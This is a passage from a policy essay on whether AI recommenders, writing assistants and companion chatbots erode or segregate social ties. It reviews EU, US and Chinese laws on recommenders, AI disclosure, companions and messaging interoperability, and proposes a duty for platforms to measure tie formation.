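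Disclosure can make a design less effective. *Me, My Echo Chamber, and I* (2018) describes an experiment that showed Twitter users how politically one-sided their networks were. When it also recommended accounts to follow, participants became slightly less willing to talk to someone with different views. The evidence is weak (p = 0.08), but it fits the finding that a party label prompts people to block an account. A platform could be open about its policy without labelling individuals' politics. Its settings could explain that some suggestions come from outside a user's usual circles, as X explained its new rule to the volunteers who rate notes.

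A platform could also avoid recording anyone's group. Community Notes infers patterns of disagreement without asking users about their party, Su and colleagues varied suggestions by cluster, and Weng and colleagues promoted less popular restaurants. These methods intrude less on privacy, but the platform then can't tell whether it has brought together Dutch and French speakers or two clubs of Dutch-speaking cyclists. Independent researchers could find out by surveying volunteers about their language or party, so the recommender never needs this information.

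User control answers the objection best because it lets people reject a goal they don't share. Users need a real alternative, such as suggestions based only on common friends, and the platform must not keep switching them back to cross-group suggestions. Many people may choose the alternative, as many chose the flattering chatbot. A platform that respects their choice will mix groups less than the models predict, because nobody in those models can opt out.

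## What existing laws reach and what they miss

Several laws already apply to the systems that companies would have to redesign. Legislators wrote most of them to address illegal content, deception or self-harm, but each is relevant to a premise of the argument that AI intermediaries divide people. Rules on recommender systems affect whom people come across, and one also covers effects on society as a whole. Disclosure rules affect how rewarding people find a conversation. Rules on companions affect how much of people's contact is with an AI instead of another person, and rules on messaging services affect how easily people can replace the ties they lose.

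### Recommenders under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) has the most direct rules on the selection of contacts and posts. Article 27 of the Council of the EU's text requires online platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommender systems, and why. This probably includes systems that recommend people, since a suggested contact is also information on a screen. Els could learn that a site ranks suggested contacts by common friends, but not that this favours other Dutch speakers, because the rule doesn't require platforms to explain the effects of their criteria.

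Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests, so ranking by common friends arguably counts. A platform could comply by suggesting the same popular accounts to everyone, but following a celebrity rarely leads to a social tie. The option also helps only people who choose it. In the X experiment, people who switched to the chronological feed hardly changed whom they followed.

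Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as very large platforms. Every year, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, take reasonable measures against them and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the EU's guide to the Act.

### Could lost ties count as a systemic risk?

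Article 34 requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections or public security; and a group of harms that includes harm to public health, harm to minors and serious harm to people's well-being. The loss of social ties is not listed, so a regulator would have to show that it leads to one of these harms.

Tie loss fits best under well-being. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, notes in its second annual report on systemic risks that platforms have mentioned effects on relationships as a danger of compulsive use. Segregation is harder to place there, because someone can lose touch with every acquaintance who supports another political party and still feel well.

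Segregation fits better under civic discourse. In Golub and Jackson's example, the wrong policy wins a vote because people in two groups have mostly shared evidence within their own group. The Board's warning that civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" and includes tolerating opposing views is about restricting lawful speech. A recommender that suggested a wider range of people would not remove anyone's posts.

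A loss of cross-group ties could therefore count as a systemic risk if it stemmed from the platform's design and had a negative effect on civic discourse. The effect need only be "foreseeable", not proven. LinkedIn's experiments, for example, showed that its recommender could change the structure of members' networks. Yet *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD, found that LinkedIn's risk report largely concluded that the platform's professional focus reduces systemic risk. Platforms make the first assessment themselves, and they have little reason to look for a harm that the law does not name.

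The Board reports concerns that friend suggestions can introduce children to adults they don't know, who might groom them. People differ in age as they do in language or political party, so a rule that rewarded all ties between groups could conflict with rules that protect children.

Whether lost ties count as a systemic risk also affects who can study them. Under Article 40, researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms if a national regulator approves their application. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Their research must help to detect or understand systemic risks, or to assess measures against them. Since detection is enough, a team should not have to prove the harm before it sees the data. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that researchers were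 willing to propose possible examples of systemic risk even though the term was vague. But access to records doesn't let researchers randomize the suggestions that users see. Regulators can ask a platform to explain how it tested its recommender, which might reveal trials that the company has already run.

The larger gap is that these duties cover only very large platforms and search engines. They cover an AI feature built into one of these services, but not a separate companion app or writing assistant unless the Commission designates it. The DSA therefore applies more readily to the bookkeeper's Instagram feed than to the chatbot that replaced her colleague.

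### Must a friend know that an assistant wrote the message?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and AI that interacts with people, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left Article 50 in place, apart from a narrow exception on labelling for older generative systems.

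Suppose an AI assistant drafts the bookkeeper's apology to her cousin, and she reads and sends it. The Act almost certainly doesn't require anyone to tell the cousin. Companies must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, but the cousin is interacting with the bookkeeper. Companies must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, with an exception for standard editing. The cousin wouldn't see the mark unless her app checked for it, and pasting the text into a message might remove it. Users must disclose AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and personal, non-professional use is exempt.

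The Polish driver has little more protection, even though the bookkeeper writes to him for work, because a delivery notice is not published to inform the public. But if she sent him a voice message in an artificial copy of her voice, her employer would probably have to disclose that it was a deepfake.

The answer changes if an agent writes to the cousin on its own. If the cousin replies and the agent answers without the bookkeeper reading either message, the cousin is in effect talking to an AI, and the company should have to make that clear. A message the bookkeeper approves with one tap is harder to classify, but her approval probably makes it legally hers, even if she gave it little thought. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content.

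A law could go further and require a label on every message that an AI drafted. In the earlier example of the cousins' notes, the chance that a thoughtful note came from a grateful cousin fell from 80% to 57% once assistants were available. Reliable labels would bring it back to 80% for unlabelled notes, so cousins who wrote their own would get credit for the effort again.

But nobody could enforce such a rule without reading private messages. If half of those who used an assistant left the label off, there would be a 67% chance that the sender of an unlabelled note was grateful. People who obeyed the rule would be worse off than those who ignored it. A grateful cousin with dyslexia who used an assistant for spelling would have to either break the law or seem insincere. Requiring a notice on messages that agents send without approval makes more sense, because the company controls the sending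 and can add the notice itself.

### Companion laws and other people

Rules on companions are newer and more specific. The table shows the main ones.

| Place | Status | Main requirements | Link to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI; suicide and self-harm protocols; for known minors, a reminder to take a break at least every three hours; annual reports | Referral to crisis services |
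| New York | In force since 5 November 2025 | Notice to all users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours; self-harm protocol | Referral to crisis services |
| China | In force since 15 July 2026 | Design requirements; limits on content for minors | A rule in the 2025 draft on replacing social interaction |
| United States, federal | Proposals; the House passed a child-safety package in June 2026 and a Senate committee advanced other proposals in August | Protections for children from chatbots and addictive design | Parental safeguards in one bill |

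California's law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law was partly a response to concerns about how these chatbots affect relationships, and a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis mentions users' "real-world relationships" as well as their mental health. But the law's requirements deal with deception, self-harm, sexual content and long sessions. The annual reports it requires cover crisis referrals and safety protocols, so they will not show whether users see less of their friends.

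New York's notice applies to adults as well as minors. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to \$15,000 a day, but that users cannot sue under the law. In California, people injured by a violation can sue.

A three-hour reminder would miss most of the displacement that researchers have studied. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial used it for a few minutes a day, and even someone who talked to a companion for an hour every evening would never trigger the reminder. Users also gain little from being told that a companion is not human if they already know, and the people who felt understood by a sycophantic AI knew it was an AI.

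New York's law exempts systems that businesses use only for customer service or employee productivity, and those that mainly provide efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. These exemptions are sensible for a law about emotional attachment, but the best experimental evidence that AI displaces contact comes from people who mostly used ChatGPT for productivity. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies are also seeking exemptions for some of their most important products in new state laws.

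According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), China's rules cover services that imitate human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. The Chinese regulator's December 2025 draft came closer to addressing displacement than the American laws do. Under the draft, providers were not to make replacing social interaction a design goal, and they had to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final version puts its design requirements in Article 10, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*.

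Companies could fairly easily comply with a ban on a design goal, since few set out to replace their users' friends. But a companion can replace them as a side effect of being pleasant and always available. To detect this, a regulator would need to compare users' contact with other people before and after they started using the product or, preferably, compare people randomly chosen to use it with people who were not.

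American federal proposals focus on children. The sponsors of the SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June 2026, cite children's reliance on chatbots for companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another bill, from July, that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. Congress may struggle to agree on any version. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

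Protecting children first is reasonable, since they are still learning how to make friends. But these bills would do nothing for an adult who stops calling an old flatmate, or for an elderly tenant whose volunteer visitor is replaced by an app.

### One company between two people

Whom a person stays in touch with also depends on which company controls the service they use to communicate. Suppose the bookkeeper can reach the driver only on WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and only Meta's assistant works there. Meta would then decide how the assistant sorts the driver's messages, which ones it summarizes and whether it reminds the bookkeeper to write to him.

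The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits such control. Article 7 requires the largest messaging services to connect with rival services on request, free of charge and without weakening encryption. The Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger in September 2023. One-to-one messages came first, group chats followed after two years, and calls are due by September 2027. Users can decide whether to accept contact from other services. If the driver accepts such contact, the bookkeeper could move to a messenger with a different assistant, or none, and still write to him.

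Interoperability would do little to reduce segregation unless different groups used different apps. If Dutch speakers in a city mostly used one app and Polish speakers another, connecting the apps would help ties between the groups more than ties within them. Article 7 also covers only connections between messaging services, so a company that makes only an assistant gets no clear right under it to work inside WhatsApp.

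Data-portability laws let people take their information elsewhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, as long as this does not harm the rights of others. The EU's Digital Markets Act adds continuous, real-time access for users of designated services. These rights help people move a list of contacts, but they help less with what an assistant has inferred, such as which friends a user neglects or which subjects upset her sister. The GDPR right doesn't clearly cover such inferences, and moving them could expose the sister's private life to another company. Someone who has used an agent for years may therefore find it hard to leave, even if she can take all her contacts with her.

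### Acting now or waiting

The main argument for acting now is that lost ties are hard to restore, even though a company can change a recommender overnight. Two people who have not spoken for five years may never get back in touch. Consumers are also unlikely to demand a remedy, because they may not notice the ties they lose and some of the harm falls on others.

Those who would wait to legislate can point out that nobody has shown that AI intermediaries reduce cross-group ties across a society. The displacement experiments did not record which groups people's contacts belonged to, and in the chat-room experiment, relational assistance reduced segregation. Restricting writing assistants now might remove a tool that brings people together.

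Free expression is a strong reason not to dictate whom platforms recommend. People have a right to choose their friends, and a government that set a target for friendships between supporters of different parties would need to know who supports which party. US courts might also strike down a rule that dictated recommendations, since the Supreme Court wrote in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to present can be protected expression. The objection is weaker against a rule that makes companies explain their recommender or offer an alternative, because the government wouldn't be choosing anyone's contacts.

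Limits on use could also hurt people who depend on AI. A compulsory cut-off after an hour could leave a housebound man with nothing to do for the rest of the evening. A woman with a speech impairment may use an assistant to keep up with friends who would otherwise lose patience. Average effects can hide such cases. If a product caused 90 people to lose one hour each with others and 10 people to gain five, the average would be a loss of 0.4 hours, but banning it would take away the five hours that each of the 10 had gained. Reminders that users can switch off would do less harm than fixed limits.

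Defining the harm is also difficult. Someone who escapes a violent relative loses a tie but is better off. A minority that builds its own newspapers and clubs may become more segregated while gaining political influence. A simple target for the share of ties that cross groups could reward the wrong result, because that share can rise while people lose ties both within and between groups. These are strong objections to a legal duty to achieve some level of mixing, but much weaker objections to studying what is happening. Delay will make that research harder, because there will be fewer people and towns without AI to use for comparison.

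### A duty to measure

Platforms' DSA reports would not settle the question. Liberties and EPD examined the risk reports that seven services released in late 2025 and found that they listed many measures but gave no baseline figures, no indicators of how varied users' exposure was and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. According to the Board, some civil-society organisations have asked platforms to publish the results of their internal experiments. Even data on exposure would not be enough, because a user can see posts by French speakers without knowing any French speakers.

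A useful reporting duty would start with a common definition of a tie. Platforms and messaging services could count two people as tied if each had written to the other in at least three different months of a year. They would report how many ties began and lapsed, and the average number of ties per person. They would also have to count separately any messages that an AI agent sent without a person reading them.

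The companies should not infer anyone's ethnicity or politics for this purpose. Instead, an independent body, such as a national statistics office, could survey volunteer users about the language, age and party of their contacts. With 10,000 people in each of two groups, ten ties per person and the assumptions used earlier, the survey could reliably detect a fall of about 0.9 percentage points in a cross-group share of 25%. The companies would receive only the totals.

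A large provider would also have to leave some randomly chosen towns or workplaces without a new feature for a year before introducing it to everyone. Withholding it from scattered individuals would be easier, but their contacts who had the feature could still affect them and distort the results. Disabled people could opt out of the delay, because a company should not have to withhold a tool they need. The provider would state in advance which outcomes it would measure and publish the results even if it found no effect.

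Chatbot companies, by contrast, don't know whom their users see, but they could help the independent body recruit users for the year-long survey of 20 acquaintances suggested earlier. Some users could receive a small payment to use the chatbot less, as in the two-week experiment, so that researchers could compare them with the rest. The duty would need to apply above a set number of users, whether the company called its product a companion, an assistant or a search engine.

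The Commission could introduce part of this for the largest platforms without a new law. Article 35 of the DSA lets it issue guidelines on how to deal with particular risks, and Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how platforms test their systems. Compulsory trials and any duty on separate assistants and private messaging services would probably need new legislation.

Collecting this information is risky because a record of who talks to whom is valuable to the police, advertisers and abusive partners. Providers should therefore compute the totals from records they already hold and store nothing extra. In a town with only twelve Tamazight speakers, even a published change in their ties could reveal which two people had quarrelled. The statistics office could combine the figures for such towns before publishing, though this would make the effects on small language communities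 harder to see.
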